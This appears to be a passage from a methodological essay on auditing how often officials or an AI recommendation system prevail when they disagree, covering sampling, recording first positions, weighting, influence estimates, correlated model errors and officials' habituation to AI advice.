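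Schumaker could not draw his Lawrence issues at random, because no complete list of them existed. He used issues covered by opinion surveys and thought controversial ones were probably over-represented. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided the need for such a list. American law requires organizations to file reports on their lobbying, so they drew reports at random, contacted a lobbyist at each organization, and asked about the last federal issue the lobbyist had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. On most of them little changed over the next four years, a pattern that a study of famous disputes would probably have missed.

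In New Haven, a random draw would have answered the charge that Dahl chose whatever decisions were visible. When every decision has a known chance of selection, results from the sample apply to the whole list, with a calculable margin of error. But someone still has to decide what belongs on the list. The lobbying sample, for example, includes only issues on which at least one organization was lobbying.

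Random sampling also loses depth, because nobody could interview the participants in thousands of cases as Dahl's team did for a few dozen decisions. A sampled record can show what an official thought and how the case ended, but not who had talked to whom beforehand. A random sample will also usually miss the rare decisions that shape many others, such as the choice of which AI system to buy. The design therefore adds a few key issues, which the auditor reconstructs as Dahl did, from interviews and documents.

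### The procedure

Take a benefits agency where an AI system recommends an outcome and an official decides.

1. Draw the boundary of the institution around every step between a case's arrival and its result. If a contractor's software sorts applications before the staff see them, that step is inside the boundary.
2. Define one decision. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, offer a usable rule for accountants, which is to start a new unit of work whenever the output, or the test for accepting it, changes. Copying a loan balance from a file and choosing an assumption about future losses are then separate units. If an official approves 300 letters with one click, count 300 decisions but mark them as linked.
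3. List every decision in a fixed period, such as a year, working from the log of incoming cases.
4. Sort the list by field and by stakes. Polsby's criteria for important issues had no thresholds, so the agency must set its own in advance. A case might be high-stakes if it could cost someone a month's income, or if the agency could not reverse the result within 30 days. The AI system's own rating of a case should not settle this, because a case it wrongly rated as minor would then get less scrutiny.
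5. Have a computer draw cases at random within each group as they arrive, before anyone sees the AI's output. By the end of the year it would be too late to collect first positions.
6. Add key issues by published criteria. These could include any choice that sets the rules for more than 10,000 later decisions, and the disputes that staff and claimants name most often. Examine all of these and report them separately.

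Steps 4 to 6 follow ordinary auditing practice, as set out in *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies. Auditors examine every item that is too important to leave to sampling. They may sort the rest into similar groups, and each of these items must have a chance of selection. They then project what they find to the items they did not examine. An auditor who checks every twentieth item out of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatement would project $60,000 for the whole account. The standard is about errors in accounts, so it supports this way of drawing the sample but does not cover how to recognize a disagreement.

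The unemployment programme is closer to Dahl's method. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, states draw random samples of claims every week, and trained investigators check each one by "reconstructing the UI claims process." For 15 items of information, they record the value before and after their investigation. The programme was still running in 2025, when the department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* gave states instructions for completing that year's samples.

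The programme also illustrates a problem that can arise in step 2. Its paid sample consists of weekly payments, so someone who draws benefits for 20 weeks is 20 times as likely to appear as someone who draws them for one. An audit that samples decisions will likewise over-represent people whose cases generate many of them. The auditor has to correct for this if the question is about people rather than decisions.

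### A million decisions

Suppose the agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, 10,000 of them high-stakes, and the official's first position differs from the AI's recommendation in 2 per cent of each kind. This gives 19,800 low-stakes disagreements and 200 high-stakes ones. The agency can collect at most 45,000 first positions.

| | Simple random draw of 45,000 | Separate draws of 40,000 and 5,000 |
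|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes cases drawn | 44,550 | 40,000 |
| Disagreements among them | 891 | 800 |
| High-stakes cases drawn | 450 | 5,000 |
| Disagreements among them | 9 | 100 |

The numbers are averages, and a real draw would vary around them. Nine disagreements are too few to show who usually prevails. If officials won about half of them, the margin of error would be roughly 33 percentage points either way. With 100 disagreements it falls to about 10 points, or about 7 after adjusting for the draw having taken half of all the high-stakes cases. In exchange, the margin for low-stakes disagreements rises only from about 3.3 points to 3.5.

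The separate draws leave the sample out of proportion. High-stakes cases make up a ninth of the disagreements in the sample but only a hundredth of those in the agency. To restore the true proportions, the auditor gives each sampled case a weight equal to the number of cases it stands for:

- low-stakes: 990,000 ÷ 40,000 = 24.75
- high-stakes: 10,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2

The 800 low-stakes disagreements then stand for 800 × 24.75 = 19,800, and the 100 high-stakes ones for 100 × 2 = 200. Together they make 20,000, or 2 per cent of a million.

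Suppose officials won 600 of the 800 low-stakes disagreements but only 30 of the 100 high-stakes ones. Without weights, their success rate is 630 out of 900, or 70 per cent. With weights, it is (600 × 24.75 + 30 × 2) ÷ 20,000, or about 75 per cent. The weighted rate is the right one for the agency as a whole, but low-stakes cases almost entirely determine it, so it doesn't show that officials lost most of the high-stakes disagreements. The auditor should always give the rate for each group as well.

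The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the rates in existing field records range from under 1 per cent of mammograms to about half of bail cases. A small pilot would show which end of that range is closer to the agency's own rate. If officials and the AI disagreed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, the 5,000 high-stakes cases would contain about 25 disagreements, and the agency might do better to collect first positions for all 10,000 cases.

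### Recording the first position

Officials have to record their first positions before they see the AI's output, because otherwise an auditor can't tell deference from agreement. For this reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on how workers use AI advice, showed participants the recommendation only after they had made an initial choice.

People also move part of the way towards advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. On average, their final answers moved 51 per cent of the way to the AI's figure, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. For example, an expert who first says 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given up half of a 20-point disagreement. A record of only the last two numbers would show a 10-point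 disagreement and no change in the expert's estimate.

The official should not see the AI's output even while reading the file. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants' estimates stayed closer to a figure shown before the background material than to one shown after it. The figures were not AI advice. The paper's effect size (0.52) also does not match its own averages, which imply nearly 0.8, so only the direction of the result is worth relying on. Hints about the AI's output matter too, such as the missing "normal" tags in the German screening study.

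Huang and colleagues describe how software could enforce the order. The screen hides the AI's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100, and a checking program rejects any record that does not begin with these entries. They have not tested the protocol on accountants, and they warn that a mistaken first view can itself anchor later judgment.

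That warning matters for an audit, because officials may defend an answer harder once they have written it down. Being watched may have the same effect. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with added reason to worry about how others saw them followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

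To measure this distortion, the agency can draw another random group of cases in which officials work as usual, and compare how often the final outcome matches the AI's recommendation. Suppose officials initially disagree with the AI in 2 per cent of cases in both groups, and the outcome matches in 98.4 per cent of the cases with recorded first positions and 99.2 per cent of the ordinary ones. Officials who had recorded a position then gave way in 0.4 per cent of all cases, which is 20 per cent of their disagreements. In ordinary work they gave way in 1.2 per cent of all cases, or 60 per cent of their disagreements. A gap of less than one point in the matching rate would therefore mean that officials who usually give way in ordinary work usually prevail when the agency records their positions.

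The time needed depends on the work. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people who rated the harmlessness and helpfulness of AI responses. Each rating took slightly under a minute on average, not counting long pauses, and recording their reasoning aloud took far longer. At one minute each, 40,000 low-stakes first positions would take about 670 hours. If a high-stakes file needs half an hour, which is a guess, 5,000 would take 2,500 hours. The total is nearly two years of one person's work, or about three hours a year for each of 1,000 officials. It would make sense to ask for reasons only on key issues. Huang and colleagues expect their protocol to add time but have not measured how much.

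Missing records can ruin the result because disagreements are so rare. If officials failed to record their first position in 2 per cent of the 5,000 high-stakes cases, the 100 missing records would equal the expected number of disagreements. The PCAOB has a sensible test for this problem: assume that every missing item is an error and see whether the conclusion changes. Here the auditor would assume that officials disagreed and lost in all 100 cases. The unemployment programme completes about 98 per cent of its paid cases, and an audit of disagreements would need a higher rate.

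### Cases and options missing from the list

Even a complete list of decisions does not show every disagreement. Most of the agency's cases are outside the sample and have no record of the official's first position, so any approval of the AI's recommendation is recorded as agreement. To test these apparent agreements, the auditor can draw 1,000 of them, remove the recommendation and the outcome from the files, and ask other officials of the same rank to decide the cases again.

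People also differ from one another, so some of the new decisions would depart from the AI's even if every original approval had been sincere. The sampled cases with first positions provide a baseline. Suppose that officials who decide those cases again, blind, depart from the AI in 6 per cent of the cases where the first official had agreed with it, and in 60 per cent of those where the first official had disagreed. If they depart from it in 9 per cent of the 1,000 apparent agreements, the share *d* in which the original official had privately disagreed satisfies

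9 = 6 × (1 − *d*) + 60 × *d*

which gives *d* = 3 ÷ 54, or about 5.6 per cent. With 1,000 cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 2 and 9 per cent. The method also assumes that the two sets of cases are alike, so the auditor should compare them field by field.

An AI system may also close cases before any official sees them, so a sample of officials' decisions would miss those cases. Auditors face the same problem with unrecorded sales, which they cannot find by sampling the recorded ones. The PCAOB's standard suggests starting from the shipping documents instead. The equivalent at the agency is the log of everything that arrived. The unemployment programme once had a similar gap. Its data on paid claims go back to January 1988, but it began to investigate denied claims only in August 2001. For more than thirteen years, it could find people whom a state had wrongly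 paid but not those it had wrongly refused. States now sample 150 claims for each of three types of denial. NELP, an American group that campaigns for workers' rights, used these samples in *Workers Denied* (2025) to check how often states refuse people improperly.

Suppose the agency's system closes 200,000 applications a year by itself. The auditor draws 2,000 of them and mixes them, unmarked, into officials' ordinary work. If officials take 40 of them further, the projection is 40 × 100 = 4,000 a year, with a margin of error from about 2,800 to 5,200. These are disagreements in which the system's decision stood without any official knowing there was a case.

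Options can disappear in the same way. When a system reduces 60 bids for a contract to a shortlist of five, the official's first position may be a choice among only those five. The official could choose from all 60 before seeing the shortlist, but few people have time to read 60 bids. A quicker check is to add one randomly chosen discarded bid, unmarked, to some shortlists. If officials choose it in 50 of 1,000 trials, then in at least 5 per cent of cases the system removed a bid they preferred to the five it shortlisted. The true share is probably higher, because each trial tests only one of the 55 discarded bids.

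Nobody forms a view on some matters, such as the unreviewed code changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied. The auditor should record these cases as "no position" rather than as agreement, and have qualified people decide a random sample of them without the AI. Their answers would show how often someone would have objected, though nobody was overruled in those cases.

Requests that never became cases are the hardest to find. Tenants may stop reporting repairs because an automated assistant has told them that they do not qualify. The unemployment samples also miss people who never filed a claim. To find such nondecisions, the auditor needs a different list, such as a register of all tenants, from which to draw a few hundred people at random and ask what they gave up requesting, when and why.

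## Scoring who prevails when people and AI systems disagree

Once the auditor at the benefits agency has a sample of cases and the official's first position in each, the auditor can count how often the official and the AI system prevailed, much as Dahl counted adopted proposals and vetoes. The AI system prevails when its recommendation becomes the outcome although the official at first favored a different one, so the count doesn't assume that the system wants anything.

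### The record for each case

The auditor needs six entries for each case. In the example below, the AI system picked out an old claim and proposed that the claimant repay money.

| Entry | What the auditor records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Who started the case or proposed the action | The AI system |
| First position | The official's answer before seeing the AI's output, with the time | No repayment |
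| AI recommendation | The output, with the time and the version of the system | Repay $2,400 |
| Veto | Who stopped a proposal, and who asked them to | None |
| Final outcome | What the agency did | Repay $1,000 |
| Stakes | High or low, by a rule the agency set beforehand | High |

The outcome here matched neither position, so a third option prevailed. Sums of money seldom match exactly, so the auditor should set a margin before scoring. If the margin were 5 per cent of the gap between the two positions, or $120, a final demand for $2,300 would count as a win for the AI.

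Whoever starts a case largely decides what the dispute will be about. An official who cancels a repayment demand vetoes the AI's proposal, and an automated check that holds up a payment vetoes the official's approval. The auditor should therefore report results separately for cases started by people and cases started by the AI.

Software can fill in most of the record. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a design in which clinicians accept, modify or reject each recommendation with one or two clicks, and the software stores any alternative they choose. It warns that even ten seconds of form-filling is too much on a platform that handles dozens of recommendations an hour. But this record begins with the clinician's reply to the AI, so the agency would have to add the person's initial position, at least for its sampled cases.

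### The prevailing share

The AI's prevailing share is the number of disagreements in which its recommendation became the outcome, divided by the total number of disagreements. The person's share and the third option's share use the same denominator, so the three add up to 100 per cent. The auditor excludes cases in which nobody formed a first position and reports their number separately.

Suppose the agency's sample again contains 800 low-stakes and 100 high-stakes disagreements, but officials do worse on the low-stakes ones than in the earlier example.

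| | AI prevails | Person prevails | Third option prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes disagreements | 600 | 175 | 25 |
| High-stakes disagreements | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of all 900, unweighted | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Share with sampling weights | 74.6% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Share if each high-stakes case also counts a hundredfold | 52.4% | 36.0% | 11.6% |
| Share of high-stakes disagreements alone | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |

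The AI's unweighted share is 630 ÷ 900. With the sampling weights of 24.75 for low-stakes cases and 2 for high-stakes ones, it becomes:

(600 × 24.75 + 30 × 2) ÷ 20,000 = 14,910 ÷ 20,000 = 74.6%

To count each high-stakes case a hundredfold, the auditor multiplies the high-stakes part of both totals by 100:

(14,850 + 60 × 100) ÷ (19,800 + 200 × 100) = 20,850 ÷ 39,800 = 52.4%

The weight of one hundred is a judgement about importance that nobody can derive from the data, so, as with the convention hall in the invented city, it helps to find the weights at which the answer changes. The AI's share falls below half once a high-stakes case counts for more than about 124 low-stakes ones, and officials overtake the AI at about 263. Someone who thinks that losing a month's income matters fifty times as much as a trivial correction can therefore say that the AI prevails in most disagreements, even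 after weighting them by importance.

Calculating the share from high-stakes disagreements alone avoids the need for such a weight. There are only 100 of these, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 40 per cent, which is still below half.

An ordinary override log would leave out most of these disagreements because it records only final decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation. Here, those are the 225 cases that officials won and the 45 that ended in a third option, a total of 270, or 0.6 per cent of the 45,000 cases. The 630 cases in which officials gave way would be among the 44,730 approvals, so a manager reading the log could conclude that officials almost always agreed with the AI's recommendations.

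Poland's job centres once used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups that affected what help they could get. Clerks had the final say, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they overrode the program in just under 1% of cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The low rate is therefore poor evidence that clerks agreed with the program, but without a record of their first positions, nobody can say how often they disagreed.

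### Prevailing and having influence

An AI's recommendation can match the final decision without having influenced it. An official might refuse a claim at first, then notice a document they had missed and approve the claim, as the AI had recommended. To find out how often this happens, the agency can keep the AI's recommendation sealed in a random group of cases until the official has made a decision. The system stores the recommendation so the auditor can compare it with the decision afterwards.

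Suppose the AI prevails in 75 per cent of low-stakes disagreements when officials see its output. In the sealed group, officials end up at the hidden recommendation in 15 per cent of disagreements. The AI's influence is the difference:

0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60

This is Dahl's 1957 subtraction, and also Barry's success minus luck. A sealed group of 10,000 low-stakes cases would contain about 200 disagreements, enough to give the 15 per cent a margin of error of about five percentage points. Claimants can still benefit from the AI's advice, because the agency can open the recommendation once the official's decision is on record and allow a correction before the decision takes effect. The auditor scores the decision the official made before seeing the recommendation.

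A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has tried a version of this comparison in a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score that judges also used in the Utah trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge's decision matched the score's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases where the judge did not see the score and 75.5 per cent where the judge did. Showing the score therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 2 to 10.

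Most of the agreement was luck in Barry's sense. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of the cases where the court withheld it. If seeing the score never pushed the judge away from it, the judge gave way in about 19 per cent of disagreements (5.6 ÷ 30.1) and prevailed in the rest. The trial had 1,891 cases, the same number as a trial in which *Man and machine* says the score was followed 70 per cent of the time. In the published table, 70 per cent is how often the judge matched recommendations that the court had withheld, so it cannot be evidence of influence.

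An AI's answer can also stand more often when fewer people see it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two ways of combining people and AI on ten sets of tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. In the first, people saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI answered separately, and if they differed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. The researchers calculated the second method's results by pairing answers that people had given without AI advice.

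People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Based on the published rates, the AI's answer prevailed in about 29 per cent of disagreements when people received its advice and about 64 per cent when a second person broke the tie. Persuasion cannot explain the higher figure, because the tiebreakers never saw the AI's answer. The AI still influenced the outcome, because a second person was consulted only when it disagreed, and otherwise the first person's answer stood.

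### Prevailing and being right

Berger and colleagues used tasks with known answers, so they could also check who was right. When the AI was right and the person had first disagreed, people accepted its advice only 34 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Because the AI was right more often than it was wrong in these disagreements, people were wrong in about 57 per cent of the ones they won.

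The tiebreaking method was more accurate by about 4.5 percentage points on average, even though the person's first answer prevailed less often. An agency that tried to maximize the share of disagreements in which its officials prevail could therefore make worse decisions. Maximizing the AI's share would be no better. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 per cent of the time, so the advisory method might be preferable where the AI's mistakes are unusually serious.

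A score can influence decisions without improving them. In Dane County, the score moved the judge's decisions towards its recommendations but did not change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, partly because the score would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended if released.

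Outside an experiment with known answers, the auditor often cannot tell who was right. If a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. A benefits agency that refuses a claim may never learn whether the claimant could have proved it with more time. The agency could ask three experienced officials to decide disputed cases without seeing either side's position. Their majority view may be wrong, but it is better evidence of the correct answer than which side prevailed.

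### Misreadings and defences

Officials who give way may simply recognize that the AI is right. This defence is reasonable, and the auditor can test it by comparing how often they give way when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the panel sides with the AI in 60 of the 100 high-stakes disagreements and against it in the other 40. The AI's 30 wins could divide in two very different ways:

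| | AI right (60 cases) | AI wrong (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials tell good advice from bad | Gave way in 27 (45%) | Gave way in 3 (7.5%) |
| Officials cannot tell them apart | Gave way in 18 (30%) | Gave way in 12 (30%) |

The prevailing share is 30 per cent in both rows, but only the first row gives the defence much support. Officials who can't tell good advice from bad might still do well to follow a very accurate system every time. But then their review adds little, and the agency should not count it as a safeguard.

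A high share for the AI may also reflect the power of the people who set its rules. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, examined how Poland built the program its job centres used from 2014 to 2019, which followed fixed rules instead of learning from data. They found that the program departed from the law it was meant to implement, and that the labour ministry and the employment service, more than the programmers, made many of the important choices. A clerk who disagreed with the program and gave way had therefore lost to officials elsewhere in government, and the program applied those officials' decisions in every job centre.

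The auditor can deal with this by asking whoever set the rule what result they intended in a disputed case. If a director wanted to refuse every application without an employer's letter, and the AI recommends refusal for that reason, the score should record a win for the director. If the director did not intend that result, the AI's recommendation prevailed without anyone having chosen it. Systems that learn from past cases will probably produce more of these unintended results. A win for the director shows that a person kept control, but it does not help the officials who decide individual cases or the claimants who wrongly lose money.

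The audit can also change what it measures. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a person's readiness to follow a system depends on how many cases come with its advice, how often it raises an alarm and how many of its mistakes they have seen. In their simplest model, a judge follows the advice only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60 per cent, a trial that showed the advice in half of cases would find no influence, even though the judge would always follow advice shown in every case. The models are theoretical, but the worry applies to Dane County, where one judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. For the benefits agency, sealing one case in fifty would disturb officials' habits less than sealing half, but collecting enough disagreements would take longer.

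Finally, when several AI systems agree against one official, their recommendations are not necessarily independent votes, and a second system's agreement does not prove that the first was right, because different systems often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions.

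A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent opinions. For *N* systems whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Three systems with a correlation of 0.78 would be equivalent to about 1.2. The auditor should therefore usually count agreeing systems as one position. However, according to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway. On easy claims, three systems should agree because the answer is obvious. Their agreement is most useful as evidence when the auditor has checked how often they are wrong together on the agency's own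 cases.

### What to watch over time

If the AI's share of high-stakes disagreements rose from 30 to 45 per cent over three years, that could be a bad sign or simply reflect a better system. It is more informative to track how often officials give way when the panel thinks the AI is wrong. If that rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent, officials would be losing their ability to stop mistakes. The agency would need large samples to detect such changes. With a sample of 100 high-stakes disagreements a year, the AI's overall share would have to change by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or about 9 if the agency allows for having drawn half of the cases. A change in the 40 cases where the panel thinks the AI is wrong would be harder still to detect, so the agency might have to combine several years or collect first positions in every high-stakes case.

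Disagreements may also become rarer because officials have begun to think like the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials took account of how people change as they keep using an algorithm. They propose assigning people, instead of cases, to different schedules. Some always see the output and some never do, while others start or stop seeing it part of the way through. Their measures concern results such as patients' health, but an auditor could apply the same comparisons to how often decisions match the AI's recommendation. For example:

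| Officials | Decisions that match the AI |
|---|---|
| Have never seen its output | 98.0% |
| See it for the first time | 98.5% |
| Have seen it all year | 99.5% |
| Saw it all year, then lost access | 98.8% |

The immediate effect of the AI is 0.5 points (98.5 − 98.0). Habituation, the change produced by a year of use, adds another point (99.5 − 98.5). The last row matters most for who governs the agency in the long run. Officials who no longer see the output still match it 0.8 points more often than those who never saw it, so their own judgement has moved towards the AI's. Before seeing the output, they would now disagree with it in 1.2 per cent of cases instead of 2 per cent.

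The prevailing share would miss this influence, because it counts only the disagreements that remain. The influence resembles the kind Lukes described, which shapes what people want before any dispute begins. Officials may have learned something useful from the AI or merely picked up its habits, and the panel's view of their decisions would help distinguish the two. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the comparison, so an agency that updates its system during the year would need to start a new one.

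Kulveit and colleagues ask at what point a loss of human influence becomes critical, and nobody has a number for this. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a series of reasonable decisions to delegate can add up to a serious loss, but the loss becomes permanent only if people can no longer revise the arrangement. The paper represents human agency with a value between 0 and 1 but gives no way to measure it.

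As a narrower measure, an agency could count how often officials ask for a change in the AI's rules, how often they get it and how long it takes. Suppose officials get 30 of the 40 changes they ask for in the first year, but only five of 40 in the third. The AI might prevail in 74.6 per cent of disagreements in both years, even though officials have lost most of their power to change the rules behind its recommendations.
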